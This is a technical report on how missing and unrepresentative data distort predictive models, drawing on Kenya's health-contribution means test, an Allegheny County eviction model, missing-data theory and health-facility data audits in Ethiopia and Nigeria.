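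The method uses linear regression to predict the logarithm of consumption per person from a weighted sum of 43 variables, with separate weights for towns and the countryside. The logarithm keeps a few very rich households from dominating the calculation.

The government introduced the system in October 2024. Just before the launch, allAfrica reported that a parliamentary committee doubted the system's accuracy because officials had tested it on only 2,000 people in eight counties.

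### What the reconstruction found

In May 2026 Lighthouse Reports, Africa Uncensored and The Guardian published a test of the system. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes how they rebuilt the model. After Kenya's Ombudsman intervened, the Authority disclosed the variables and the type of formula, but not the weights. The reporters obtained the 2021 survey and estimated the weights from 80% of the households. They then predicted the consumption of the other 20% and compared their predictions with the survey's figures. Academics at three universities reviewed the work.

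The model's R², the share of the variation in consumption that it explains, was 0.66 in towns and 0.46 in the countryside. Lighthouse Reports notes that similar models in other countries have comparable values. These overall figures don't show how large the errors were among the poorest and richest households. The model overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and was right for 16%. It underestimated consumption for more than 60% of the richest. It placed 39% of the poorest 40% of households above that group, and more than half of the poorest quarter above that quarter.

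The model was more likely to misjudge poor households if they had something that usually goes with being better off, such as electricity, a head of household who had finished secondary school, or a home in a richer county. In Murang'a County, an elderly farmer and his wife said in the survey that they sometimes skipped meals. The model overestimated their income, partly because they had a covered toilet and a radio and he had a year of vocational training. Under that estimate, they would have paid more than 2.5 times the correct amount.

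Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the real model's errors could differ because the Authority may have cleaned the data or adjusted the results without disclosing it. It also acknowledges that applicants fill in their own forms and may answer differently from people in a survey. The Authority says it takes some answers from government databases to prevent this, but those databases can have gaps too, like the missing treatment records of privately insured parents in the United States. The reporters did not compare the model with other ways of setting contributions, so their results do not show that another method would have done better.

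### The warning and the proposed fix

The government had heard about these problems before the launch from IDinsight, a consultancy it had hired to review the model. In a September 2024 report, which the reporters obtained, IDinsight called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". It said that the survey contained too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and that economic shocks had made the data out of date. It warned that the system would probably miscalculate what people should pay unless it got new training data.

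IDinsight proposed a model that would first sort households into low, middle and high incomes, then estimate income more closely within each group. Extra rules would correct likely mistakes, for example by lowering the estimate when the head of the household was retired. IDinsight's *Improving equity in AI for estimating household incomes* does not name the country but clearly describes this project. It reports that IDinsight staff surveyed more than 2,000 households in poor areas of 20 counties in three weeks.

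According to that account, the new model put 95% of low-income households in the correct income group, counting corrections and appeals. However, every household in the charted validation data had a low income, so a model that called everyone poor would have scored 100%. The result therefore does not measure how many richer households the new model would undercharge. IDinsight was more cautious in its report to the government, where it claimed a 7% improvement for low-income households and said that it could not state the model's accuracy without current nationwide data.

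The reporters rebuilt the two-step model and tested it on the 2021 survey, where it did worse than the original. It placed 47% of households in the right payment band, compared with 54% for the original, and overcharged a larger share of low-income households. This is good evidence that the new structure and rules did not help by themselves, but it doesn't show what IDinsight's new data would have added, because the test used only the old survey. The Authority told the reporters in November 2025 that it was still using the original model.

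Some of the overcharging may have been deliberate. David Khaoya, a health economist who helped design the system, told the reporters that the government had preferred to assess rich households correctly, even if that meant overcharging more poor ones. He reasoned that poor families could appeal, while rich families charged too little would never complain. Appeals would therefore make bad new training data, since they would include almost no undercharged households and would miss poor families who gave up before appealing.

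### What the Authority's reply shows

The Authority defended the system two days after the investigation appeared. Nyambura (2026), in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, reports the Authority's main figure, that 92% of informal households are assessed at 850 shillings a month or less. Of all assessed households, 45% pay 300 to 500 shillings and 47% pay 501 to 850. Bosire, in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*, adds that the Authority described its data as nationally representative and said the government pays for the poorest families.

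The 92% figure doesn't measure whether the charges are correct. At a rate of 2.75%, a charge of 850 shillings corresponds to an income of about 31,000 shillings a month, so the figure means only that the model estimates most informal incomes to be below that level. Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) describes a hypothetical farming family that earns 11,000 shillings but has a predicted income of 18,500. The family should pay about 303 shillings but would pay about 509, or 68% too much, and would still be among the 92%.

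The figure also leaves out households without an assessment. Earlier in the rollout, Mwanaspoti reported that 3.1 million people had taken the means test, and quoted a senior health official saying that many registrants did not complete it. If people who expect a high bill are more likely to stop halfway, the assessed households will differ from the rest. To check the charges, the Authority would need to measure consumption in a new random sample of informal households, including some that never finished the form, and compare each result with the model's estimate.

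### Which errors come from missing people

Missing records don't necessarily explain all of these errors. The Authority needed a model because payslips were lacking, but that doesn't explain why the model made the errors it did. Several other causes could produce such errors, and surveying every household in Kenya in 2021 would have removed only some of those causes.

| Cause of error | Would a complete survey in 2021 have prevented it? | Can a test on held-out survey households detect it? |
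|---|---|---|
| Regression toward the mean | No | Yes |
| Weak proxies for consumption | No | Yes |
| Changes since the survey | No | No |
| Wrong answers about consumption | No | No |
| Too few households from very poor areas | Yes | Only partly |
| People whom the survey could not reach | Yes | No |

Regression toward the mean happens because the model gives the same estimate to every household with the same answers. Some of those households are poorer than their answers suggest and others are richer, so the model's best guess lies between them. If d is how far a household's log consumption is from the average, and consumption and predictions follow a bell curve on the log scale, then

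average predicted distance = R² × d.

With the rural R² of 0.46, the average prediction for a household that consumes half the typical amount is 73% of the typical amount, which is 45% too high. For a household that consumes twice the typical amount, the average prediction is 31% too low. Better proxies would raise R² and reduce both errors, but no list of possessions will show a bad harvest or a month without work.

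This effect could account for most of the 39% error. Under the same assumptions, a model with an R² of 0.46 would wrongly place about 37% of the poorest 40% above that group's consumption cutoff. With the urban R² of 0.66, it would misplace about 27%. These figures assume a complete, accurate and current survey.

The reporters' test of the model also supports this. Their training and test households came from the same survey, so changes since 2021 could not have contributed to the errors they measured. Any such changes would add further error. If every family's consumption had fallen by 10% while its roof and radio stayed the same, predictions that had been correct would now be 11% too high, but a test on the old survey would give the same R².

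This also limits what a developer can conclude when a model does equally well on training and test data. *Social protection in Kenya* (Ng'ang'a and Khaoya, 2025) described a proxy means test for the same purpose and took similar R² values on both sets as a sign of "good generalization". It also reported that the model wrongly excluded 25.9% of the poorest 40%. Ng'ang'a and Khaoya withdrew the paper in May 2026. Similar R² values show that a model has not simply memorised its training households, but the model may still fail for people unlike those in the survey.

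This kind of test also can't detect wrong answers about consumption, because it uses the recorded answers as the correct ones. Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2024), in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, built proxy means tests from survey data in Tanzania and Malawi. They found that reporting errors and unstable weights made small households more likely to be wrongly classed as non-poor. A standard assessment would have missed the harm from these two problems, which made up as much as half of the total harm from errors in choosing who gets help, on a measure that counts mistakes as worse when they affect poorer households.

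A held-out test can partly reveal poor performance in areas where the survey included few households, but the estimates will be imprecise. Holding out a fifth of 17,000 households gives a test set of 3,400, or about 72 for each of Kenya's 47 counties if spread evenly, and only about 29 of those 72 would be in the poorest 40%. An error rate of 39% measured on 29 households has a margin of about 18 percentage points either way, so the test could not reliably distinguish a county where the model fails from one where it does fairly well.

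A held-out test cannot measure a model's errors for people the survey missed. A community health worker who helps people in Nairobi register told the reporters that some of them live on the street. Household surveys usually start from a list of dwellings, so people like these are unlikely to be in the training or test data. Before relying on a held-out result, a developer should compare the survey, group by group, with a census or another outside source, as the insurer in the invented city did with its register.

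### Shelter use as a record of homelessness

In Kenya, the survey at least measured consumption for households without income records. Sometimes an agency has a file on everyone the model will score but learns the outcome only for people who use a service. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, faced this problem when it wanted to offer rent money to tenants who might otherwise become homeless.

The county's existing programme mostly helps tenants who call a helpline. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) instead used court records of eviction cases, which include tenants who never call. In a typical group of tenants facing eviction, about 75 used homelessness services within a year, and 50 of them had not asked for help. The model picked the 100 tenants at highest risk from each group and found 28% of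 those whom the existing programme had missed. The court records therefore closed part of the coverage gap, but they still left out tenants who moved out before their landlord went to court.

The label also misses some homeless people. The model counts people as homeless only if they use a service such as a shelter, so someone who sleeps in a car, on the street or on a friend's sofa counts as housed. Vajiac and colleagues think that most homeless people in the county use a shelter at some point, especially in winter, and their 12-month window always includes a winter. They cite a one-day count in which 83% of the homeless people found were in shelters. That count is useful outside evidence about people on the street, but it would miss most of those staying with friends. The researchers also expect the label to miss more people in warmer places, so a city such as Los Angeles could not assume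 that it would work equally well.

If some tenants are less likely than others to use a shelter, for example because they can stay with relatives, the model will underestimate their risk and offer them too little of the money. Similarly, the invented district of South lost 200 home visits because its records were poorer.

A similar problem may affect people who become homeless for the first time. The model found 55% of the people who returned to homelessness services but only 4% of those who used them for the first time. Vajiac and colleagues attribute this gap to the model's reliance on past homelessness as a feature. The 4% excludes people who became homeless for the first time but stayed away from shelters, so the model could be finding an even smaller share of all newly homeless people.

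The researchers also ran the model on live data without letting it affect who got help. Of the 100 tenants it picked in September 2022, 22 used homelessness services over the next year, which matched the earlier tests. But the live trial used the same label, so it could not show whether any of the other 78 had slept in a car. To find out, the county could contact a random sample of tenants, including some the model had ranked as low risk, a year after their eviction cases and ask where they had been sleeping.

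## What the recorded data can and cannot prove about the missing data

When a facility sends no report for a month, the ministry knows as little about that month as Allegheny County knows about tenants who never used a shelter. Suppose the ministry wants to know how common malaria outbreaks are. It expects 1,000 reports, each covering one facility for one month (a facility-month). It receives 800, and 80 of them show an outbreak, meaning at least twice the usual number of cases. Reports for the other 200 facility-months are missing.

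### Two explanations for the same reports

Whether a month was reported may have nothing to do with outbreaks. In that case, 10% of the unreported months had an outbreak, the same share as in the reported months, and the true rate across all months is 10%.

| Random silence | Reported | Silent | Total | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| No outbreak | 720 | 180 | 900 | 80% |
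| All | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 80% |

Alternatively, outbreaks may overwhelm staff, so that clinics report only half of outbreak months. The 80 reported outbreaks would then be half of 160, and the true rate would be 16%.

| Overload | Reported | Silent | Total | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 80 | 80 | 160 | 50% |
| No outbreak | 720 | 120 | 840 | 86% |
| All | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 80% |

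The ministry has only three of these numbers: 80 months with a reported outbreak, 720 months reported as having none, and 200 months with no report. These are the same in both tables. The tables differ only in how many of the 200 unreported months had an outbreak, which nobody recorded.

A quantity is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it uniquely. Without an assumption about the missing reports, the outbreak rate is not identifiable. The three unknowns are the outbreak rate and the chances of a report with and without an outbreak. The data supply only two independent numbers, because the shares for "outbreak reported", "no outbreak reported" and "no report" must add up to 100%. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) gives the example of a survey in which the very rich and the very poor hide their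 incomes. Even infinitely many responses would not reveal the true distribution of income.

### Why every MNAR model has a MAR counterpart

The two tables illustrate a general theorem. *Every Missing Not at Random Model Has Got a Missing at Random Counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proved that for any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, some MAR model fits the recorded data exactly as well. The proof builds the MAR model in four steps, which also work on the overload table.

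1. Fit the MNAR model. Here it has an outbreak rate of 16%, and clinics report 50% of outbreak months and 86% of the others.
2. Rearrange the model into three parts: how often each pattern of gaps occurs (20% of months are silent), what the recorded values look like in each pattern (10% of reported months have an outbreak), and what the missing values look like (40% of silent months have an outbreak).
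3. Replace only the part about the missing values with what MAR requires, which is that they follow the same distribution as in comparable cases where the value is known. The 40% becomes 10%.
4. Compare the fit. It depends only on the first two parts, since there are no missing values to compare with the model. Those parts have not changed, so neither has the fit.

The result is the random-silence table. The same argument applies when different rows lack different items, although finding the replacement can then take repeated calculation.

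The theorem means that any preference between MAR and MNAR has to be based on something other than the fit, though one may still be more plausible than the other. Statisticians have published tests of MAR against MNAR, but Molenberghs and colleagues point out that these tests are valid only if the particular MNAR model is correct.

*Optimal nonparametric testing of Missing Completely At Random* (Berrett and Samworth, 2022) gives a simple example of how an assumption can be mistaken for evidence. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve centred on zero, and only values of zero or more are recorded. An analyst who is certain of the bell curve can tell that the negative values are missing. But the recorded data would look exactly the same if the quantity were never negative and half the values were missing at random.

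### What Little's test can show

MCAR makes a stronger claim than MAR, so it is easier to refute. The usual check is a test that the statistician Roderick Little published in 1988. It groups rows by which items are missing and compares the averages of the recorded items between groups. Li (2018), in *Little's Test of Missing Completely at Random*, gives the statistic as

d² = sum over patterns j of nⱼ (ȳⱼ − μⱼ)ᵀ Sⱼ⁻¹ (ȳⱼ − μⱼ).

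Here nⱼ is the number of rows with pattern j, ȳⱼ contains the averages of the items recorded in those rows, μⱼ contains the averages expected if all the rows came from one population, and Sⱼ contains the estimated variances and covariances of those items. If the data are MCAR, d² follows a chi-square distribution in large samples. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of items recorded in each pattern, summed over all patterns, minus the number of items in the dataset.

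With malaria counts alone, one pattern has one recorded item and the other has none, so there are 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 degrees of freedom and nothing to test. Suppose the ministry adds rainfall, which it knows for all 1,000 facility-months. There is now one degree of freedom. If rainfall averages 120 mm in reported months and 150 mm in silent ones, with an overall standard deviation of 100 mm, then

d² = (800 × 200 / 1,000) × (30/100)² = 14.4.

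The 5% threshold is 3.84, so the ministry can reject MCAR.

That result doesn't explain why the months without reports were wetter. Rain may have cut the roads, in which case the gaps are MAR once the model includes rainfall. Or rain may have brought outbreaks, which stopped the staff from reporting. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, warns that after a rejection the test can't distinguish MAR from MNAR.

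Passing the test is even weaker evidence. The overload table would usually pass if outbreaks had nothing to do with rainfall. *Testing MCAR via covariances* (2025) also found that, in simulations with 100 rows, the test became much less able to detect real departures from MCAR as the number of variables grew. The standard version in the R package naniar can't handle more than 30 variables, and a monthly health form can easily have more. Little's test is also unsuitable for categorical variables, so the ministry should use case counts rather than a yes-or-no outbreak label.

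A non-significant test result does not prove that the recorded variables explain the missing data. In Li's invented dataset of 371 blood tests, the first test rejected MCAR (p = 0.028). A related test that allowed for weight, age and sex was not significant (p = 0.32), and Li concluded that those three variables could reasonably account for the gaps. They might, but including them also raised the degrees of freedom from 14 to 84, which Li notes can make the test less powerful.

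Better tests of MCAR exist, but they are also limited. Berrett and Samworth prove that a test can detect a departure from MCAR only if no single population could have produced the data recorded under all the different patterns of gaps. Suppose each form contains two of three items, A, B and C. Among forms with the relevant pair, the correlation is 0.71 between A and C, 0.71 between B and C, and −0.71 between A and B. No population has all three correlations, so the data cannot be MCAR, even if every average agrees and Little's comparison of means finds nothing. In the outbreak example, the 800 reports provide the only recorded distribution, which a single population can always produce, so no test can detect a departure from MCAR.

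### Testing a causal graph

Mohan and Pearl get more tests out of incomplete data by drawing the suspected causes of the gaps. Their missingness graph is a causal diagram with an extra node for each incomplete item, showing whether it was recorded. Suppose clinics send a malaria form and a separate form for medicine stocks, either of which can go missing, and the ministry has rainfall for every month. Its proposed graph has four arrows:

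- rain → outbreak
- rain → malaria form arrives
- rain → stock form arrives
- outbreak → medicine used

The graph has no arrow from outbreaks or medicine use to either form, so it implies that the gaps are MAR once the analyst allows for rain. Each absent arrow is an assumption, and the ministry can test some of them.

One claim of the graph is that, in equally rainy months, medicine use is unrelated to whether the malaria form arrives. The ministry can check this in the months when the stock form arrived. Suppose 300 of those months had heavy rain. Medicine use was high in 40 of the 200 months with a malaria form (20%) and in 45 of the 100 without one (45%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 tries, so the graph is wrong.

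Another claim is that, in equally rainy months, an outbreak does not affect whether the malaria form arrives. The ministry cannot check this directly, because it would need to know about outbreaks in months with and without the form, and it knows about them only when the form arrived. In general, a claim is testable if the analyst can check it using only rows where every incomplete item it mentions is present.

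The ministry can see from the failed test where to revise its graph, but two revisions would explain the result. Outbreaks may cause both high medicine use and missing forms, or handing out medicine may take up the time that staff need for the form. If medicine use explains the missing forms, then months with the same rain and medicine use have the same outbreak rate whether or not the form arrived, and the ministry can use the stock forms to correct its estimate. That correction is not enough if outbreaks also cause missing forms in other ways. Mohan and Pearl prove that no test on the recorded data can show whether they do, because the question is again whether an item affects its own recording.

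A test can reject MAR even though every MNAR model has a MAR counterpart, because the two papers define MAR differently. Mohan and Pearl let gaps depend only on items that are complete in every row, such as rain. Molenberghs and colleagues use Rubin's looser definition, which lets the chance of each pattern of gaps depend on any values recorded in that pattern. Under this definition, medicine use could affect whether the malaria form alone is missing, but not whether both forms are missing. Few clinics would behave like that, but such a model can always match the recorded data. When only one item is incomplete, as in the 1,000 facility-months, the two definitions are the same and MAR can't be tested.

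*On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (Nabi and Bhattacharya, 2022) extends the range of testable claims. In one of its graphs, with two yes-or-no items, Mohan and Pearl's rule gives no test for the absence of a particular arrow. But seven numbers are enough to describe the graph and the data provide eight, which leaves one constraint to check. The paper also describes MNAR models with no constraints to check.

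These tests are circular if they use values the analyst filled in. For example, an analyst might fill the 200 months with no report with outbreaks at 10%, the rate in the reported months, and then check whether the two groups have the same rate. The rates will always match because the analyst used one to set the other.

### Why better fit and more data do not help

An opinion survey before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence shows how little we can learn about missing answers from a model's fit. The survey asked 2,074 people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote, and 525 didn't answer at least one of the questions. Because the government would count staying at home as a "no", what mattered was the share who would both turn out and vote "yes". Molenberghs and colleagues compared estimates from nine models with the result of the plebiscite, held four weeks after the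 survey. A higher log-likelihood means a better fit.

| Source of the estimate | Log-likelihood | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| MCAR model | −2495 | 89.2% |
| Four simpler MNAR models | −2467 to −2463 | 76.5% to 88.4% |
| Four MNAR models that fit perfectly | −2431 | 74.1% to 86.7% |
| MAR counterparts of those four | −2431 | 89.2% |
| The plebiscite | | 88.5% |

The four MNAR models that fit the recorded answers perfectly gave estimates spanning almost 13 percentage points. The estimate closest to the vote count, 88.4%, came from a model that fit the answers less well. Molenberghs and colleagues take the success of the MAR models as support for using MAR as the main analysis. That is reasonable for this survey, but it gives little support for using MAR with clinic data, where an outbreak can itself prevent a report. Researchers also needed the vote count to see which models had done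 well.

As with blank labels, more data make the estimate more precise but do not correct its error. With 80,000 reports instead of 800, the margin of error around the ministry's 10% estimate would shrink from about two percentage points either way to 0.2, even if the true rate were 16%.

A more flexible model has the same problem, because it learns more exactly how outbreaks relate to the features in months that clinics reported. Adding predictions for the unreported months does not solve it either. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that predicts the missing outcomes and then corrects the predictions by their average error on the recorded ones. If the outbreak rate in reported months is 10% and a model predicts a 4% risk for every month, the correction adds six percentage points, so the unreported months also end up at 10%.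 In the paper's tests on housing prices, every method gave biased estimates when the data were missing not at random (MNAR).

### Why filling in deleted values is weak evidence

Developers often test a method for filling gaps by deleting some recorded values and comparing the method's estimates with the originals. Suppose the ministry deletes 100 of its 800 reports at random and compares two methods. One predicts a 10% chance of an outbreak for every gap, and the other predicts 40%. The table shows their average squared errors, where lower is better.

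| Chance assigned to each gap | Error on deleted reports | Error on silent months, if overload is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The ministry would choose the 10% method, which is worse for the months it needs to fill. The deleted reports all came from months when the clinic reported, so they can't represent months when it didn't.

Yang, Suen and Chen (2025), in *Masking criteria for selecting an imputation model*, prove this in general for the common version of the test, which hides one value at a time. The test selects the method that best matches cases where the value is present. That method is right for the missing values only if the assumption in doubt holds, namely that a value has no bearing on whether it gets recorded, given the other recorded values and the pattern of the other gaps.

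A score based on squared error favours filling every gap with the average, which makes the data look less variable than they are. A ministry that used the filled-in counts to plan emergency stocks of medicine would see too few extreme months.

Even large comparisons of imputation methods rely on assumptions about why values are missing. *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?* (2025) tested 73 methods on 24 datasets, but its artificial gaps were all MCAR or MAR. It also used datasets with real gaps, but scored the methods on them with a rule that assumes MAR. *How to rank imputation methods?* (2025) notes that the missingness mechanism in real data is generally unknown and that comparisons tend to use the same simple mechanisms. Even when the gaps are MCAR or MAR, a method that does well in such comparisons may do badly on a particular dataset, as *A Practical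 Guide to Modern Imputation* (2026) warns.

Methods designed for MNAR data have the same difficulty. *Missing Pattern Recognized Diffusion Imputation Model for Missing Not At Random* (2026) acknowledges that artificially deleted values alone can't reveal the distribution of the truly missing ones. A developer can still delete outbreak months more often than others to test how a method would handle gaps caused by overload, but this test does not show whether overload caused the real gaps.

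### Information that can break the tie

The most direct way to find out why reports are missing is to read the registers for a random sample of the months with no reports. Outbreaks should appear in 10% of those months if the reports are missing at random, and in 40% if they are missing because of overload.

A fresh random sample of the whole population can also make MAR testable. Franguridi and Kapteyn (2026), in *Testing selection on observables in parametric models with refreshment samples*, used one to study people who leave a long-running US survey. Of 9,725 people in one two-year wave, 7,432 also answered in the next, when the survey added 2,264 new people. If the losses were MAR, the people who stayed could be reweighted to match the new sample. They did not match it, and the test rejected MAR (p = 0.000005). The test could not identify which characteristic made people leave, though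 declining cognition is one possibility. It also needs large samples. In simulations where a fifth of people dropped out, it detected one kind of MNAR loss in 58% to 68% of runs with 2,000 people in each sample, and in every run with 10,000.

Another solution is to use a variable that affects reporting but not the outcome. Suppose the ministry had phoned a randomly chosen half of the facilities each month to remind them to report. The calls wouldn't affect malaria, so outbreaks should be equally common in both halves.

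| | Facility-months | Reports | Reported outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 500 | 450 | 48 |
| No reminder | 500 | 350 | 32 |

The reminders produced 100 extra reports and 16 extra outbreaks, which suggests a true outbreak rate of 16%. If the silence had been random, the expected numbers of reported outbreaks would have been 45 and 35, a difference of only 10. With so few outbreaks, the gap between 16 and 10 could be due to chance, so a real ministry would need many more months of data.

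Chen and colleagues use the same calculation for bail, where judges differ in leniency and courts assign them cases more or less at random. The calculation gives the exact rate only under a further assumption. In the reminder example, it would be enough to assume that the calls raise the chance of a report by the same amount in outbreak months as in other months. If overwhelmed nurses ignore the phone, the extra reports will contain too few outbreaks. Chen and colleagues consider such assumptions overly strong, and without them the data give only a range for the rate.

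A variable that reflects the outcome can also help, if it has no other connection with reporting. Mohan and Pearl show how this works when the variable is complete. Suppose every local school records absences, and absences are high in 75% of reported outbreak months and 25% of other reported months. If p is the true outbreak rate, the share of all 1,000 months with high absences should be

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p).

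We would expect 300 such months if the forms were missing at random and 330 if they were missing because of overload, so we could use the school records to distinguish the two explanations. But the assumption would fail if a flood both closed schools and stopped forms from arriving.

Finally, the ministry may know the total number of outbreak months from a reliable outside source. If the total were 160, then 80 would have gone unreported. The source would have to define an outbreak in the same way and cover the same facilities and months. Even then, the total would not show which facilities had the missing outbreaks, which the ministry would need to know to send medicine to the right places.

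## Auditing reports against registers, visits and surveys

Finding out what happened in the months without a report requires a visit to the facility. Health ministries already make such visits for data quality audits, in which a team recounts the register entries at a sample of facilities and compares the totals with what each facility reported. These audits usually check only the reports that arrived, so a developer who wants to learn about the missing ones has to adapt the procedure.

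### How an audit works

WHO's *Site assessment of data quality* (2020) describes the procedure in detail. The next edition, *Data quality assurance*, keeps the same two forms of audit: a sample survey of facilities, and checklists that staff and district supervisors use routinely. A national estimate requires the sample survey, which works as follows.

1. Choose up to five items and a period of three months. WHO's core items are first antenatal visits, third doses of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine, people on HIV treatment, tuberculosis cases and confirmed malaria cases.
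2. Divide the ministry's list of facilities into strata, such as region, type and ownership, and draw facilities at random within each. A national audit usually needs more than 100. Because hospitals are few, auditors often visit all of them.
3. At each facility, recount the chosen events in the registers and copy the figures from the monthly reports. At the district office, add up the facilities' forms again.
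4. Divide each recount by the reported figure to get the verification factor.
5. Ask the person who compiles the reports why the numbers differ and why any reports are missing. The team also checks for training, written guidelines, blank forms and recent supervision.
6. Weight the results so that each stratum counts in proportion to its size.

A developer should audit the model's label and its most important features, even if they are not on WHO's list, because accuracy varies widely between items. *Health management information system (HMIS) data verification* (Nshimyiryo, Kirk and colleagues, 2020) reports a recount of 14 items in 76 Rwandan facilities. Reported deliveries were within 10% of the register at 98.7% of facilities, but reported numbers of women who had completed four antenatal visits on schedule were that close at only 17.4%, and most of the errors were over-reports. Deliveries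 are easy to count, but to count scheduled visits a nurse has to work out how many weeks pregnant each woman was at each visit.

Several of WHO's rules leave missing data out of the result. Auditors sample only from facilities that report to the ministry, so they don't visit any that have never reported. They may replace a facility that they can't reach with the nearest one of the same type. They also calculate the factor only where both the registers and the reports exist. In WHO's worked example, 58 of the sampled hospitals offer vaccination, and 48 of those have both registers and reports. The method multiplies the weight of the 48 by 58/48, or 1.21, so that they also represent the other ten. WHO acknowledges in its annex that this assumes the information is missing at random, which a developer may want to test.

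WHO also advises telling facilities the date of the visit several weeks ahead, so that the right staff and records are there. This prevents wasted journeys but also gives staff time to complete or alter a register. Where funding depends on the reported figures, a ministry could give a random part of the sample only a day's notice and compare the two groups' results.

### Intervals, averages and upside-down ratios

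A factor from a sample needs an interval. Konaté-Touré and colleagues, who audited malaria tests in four countries, calculate it on a logarithmic scale, where reporting twice the true number and reporting half of it are errors of equal size:

interval = exp(average log factor ± 1.96 × s / √n).

Here n is the number of facilities and s is the standard deviation of their log factors. If 25 facilities have a typical factor of 0.90 and s is 0.25, the interval runs from 0.82 to 0.99. The whole interval is below 1, which shows over-reporting. WHO treats factors between 0.9 and 1.1 as acceptable, and the interval includes values inside and outside that range, so this audit doesn't show whether the over-reporting is serious.

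The measured excess also depends on the kind of average used. In the Ethiopian comparison by Arsenault and colleagues, reported deliveries exceeded the registers by 6.5% in total and by 3% at the median facility, but the mean of the facilities' ratios implied an excess of 26%. A few extreme facilities pulled up that mean, including one that reported almost 31 times as many deliveries as its register contained. An analyst correcting a national total needs the ratio of the totals, while the median better describes a typical facility.

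Some studies invert WHO's ratio. WHO divides the recount by the report, so a factor below 1 means over-reporting. Arsenault and colleagues divided the report by the recount because they found the result easier to interpret, so in their article a factor above 1 means over-reporting. The article also cites an earlier Ethiopian audit that used WHO's ratio and found a factor of 0.80 for family planning. That factor means over-reporting, but a reader who missed the change of definition would take it for under-reporting.

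The mistake can make data less accurate if someone uses the factor to correct them. Facilities in Ethiopia's Somali region reported 23,726 deliveries, but their registers contained 16,138. Multiplying the reported number by WHO's factor of 0.68 gives the register count. Multiplying it by the inverted factor of 1.47 gives about 34,900, more than twice the register count.

A study can use WHO's ratio and still mistake over-reporting for under-reporting. *Institutionalized data quality assessments* (Njuguna, Vandi and colleagues, 2020) describes Sierra Leone's Tonkolili district as under-reporting malaria by 25.7% in 2018. But its table shows 1,827 cases in the database and 1,357 in the registers, which is over-reporting. Printing both counts beside every ratio makes such errors easy to catch.

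### Deliveries in Ethiopia

The Ethiopian register counts came from a 2016 survey of all public and private facilities that offered maternity care. Data collectors copied the monthly delivery counts for 2015 from labour-ward registers and the caesarean counts from operating-theatre registers. The table expresses the factor as a ratio in the same direction as WHO's.

| Region | Deliveries reported | Deliveries in registers | Excess in reports | Verification factor | Share of facilities compared |
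|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addis Ababa | 89,962 | 94,562 | −4.9% | 1.05 | 85% |
| Afar | 5,098 | 3,795 | 34.3% | 0.74 | 39% |
| Amhara | 167,610 | 151,628 | 10.5% | 0.90 | 34% |
| Benishangul-Gumuz | 5,842 | 5,764 | 1.4% | 0.99 | 26% |
| Dire Dawa | 8,988 | 8,184 | 9.8% | 0.91 | 90% |
| Gambella | 2,620 | 2,435 | 7.6% | 0.93 | 37% |
| Harari | 5,662 | 5,301 | 6.8% | 0.94 | 53% |
| Oromia | 841,731 | 796,264 | 5.7% | 0.95 | 90% |
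| Southern Nations | 311,603 | 284,023 | 9.7% | 0.91 | 63% |
| Somali | 23,726 | 16,138 | 47.0% | 0.68 | 58% |
| Tigray | 53,526 | 55,629 | −3.8% | 1.04 | 30% |
| Ethiopia | 1,516,368 | 1,423,723 | 6.5% | 0.94 | 64% |

Suppose the government shared out 100 million birr for maternity care in proportion to reported deliveries. Somali would get 1.56 million, which is 1.38 times its proper share of 1.13 million based on the registers. This multiple is less than 1.47 because most other regions over-report too. Addis Ababa would get 5.93 million instead of 6.64 million. A model that accurately forecast reported deliveries would divide the money the same way.

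Caesareans, by contrast, were under-reported. Facilities reported 71,542, but their registers contained 74,061. The caesarean rate is 4.7% of deliveries according to the reports and 5.2% according to the registers. Two errors that each look tolerable alone together make the reported rate about a tenth too low.

Accuracy also varied within regions. About 66% of facilities reported delivery counts within 10% of those in their registers, 29% over-reported by more than that and 5% under-reported by more than that. Public facilities, hospitals and urban facilities reported more accurately than others. Among health centres, the odds of accurate reporting were 1.55 times as high where someone had the specific job of managing data. A third of health centres had no such person.

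The survey and the reporting system shared no facility codes, so the researchers matched facilities by district, type and name, and could link only 2,479 of 3,804. Of these, 22 had no delivery register and 32 had reported no deliveries, which left 2,425. Some of the unlinked facilities probably had names spelled differently in the two sources, and others may never have reported. Arsenault and colleagues therefore think their results slightly overstate the quality of the national data.

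This makes the correction for Somali less certain than it appears in the table. The region's reports were too high at the 94 facilities that the researchers could compare. But if many of its other 67 facilities never reported, the database is missing their births, and the region's true share of the money would be larger than 1.13 million birr. Somali's registers may also be incomplete. If so, some of the apparent over-reporting would be births that staff reported but never wrote in the register.

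### Malaria tests in four countries

An audit of two related counts can also show whether the rate calculated from them is wrong. In the malaria study, which covered 16 facilities in each country, Nigeria's average factor was 0.90 for all rapid tests (interval 0.81 to 1.00) and 0.74 for positive tests (0.61 to 0.89). Suppose a Nigerian clinic with these factors reports 1,000 tests, of which 600 are positive. Its register would contain about 900 tests and 444 positives, so the positivity rate would be 49% rather than the reported 60%. For any clinic with these factors, the register's positivity rate is 0.82 (0.74/0.90) times the reported rate.

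This correction is rough because the published factors are averages that weight small clinics and busy ones equally. It also only adjusts the rate to match the register. Staff in these facilities recorded negative tests as positive more often than the reverse, so the true rate is probably a few points lower still.

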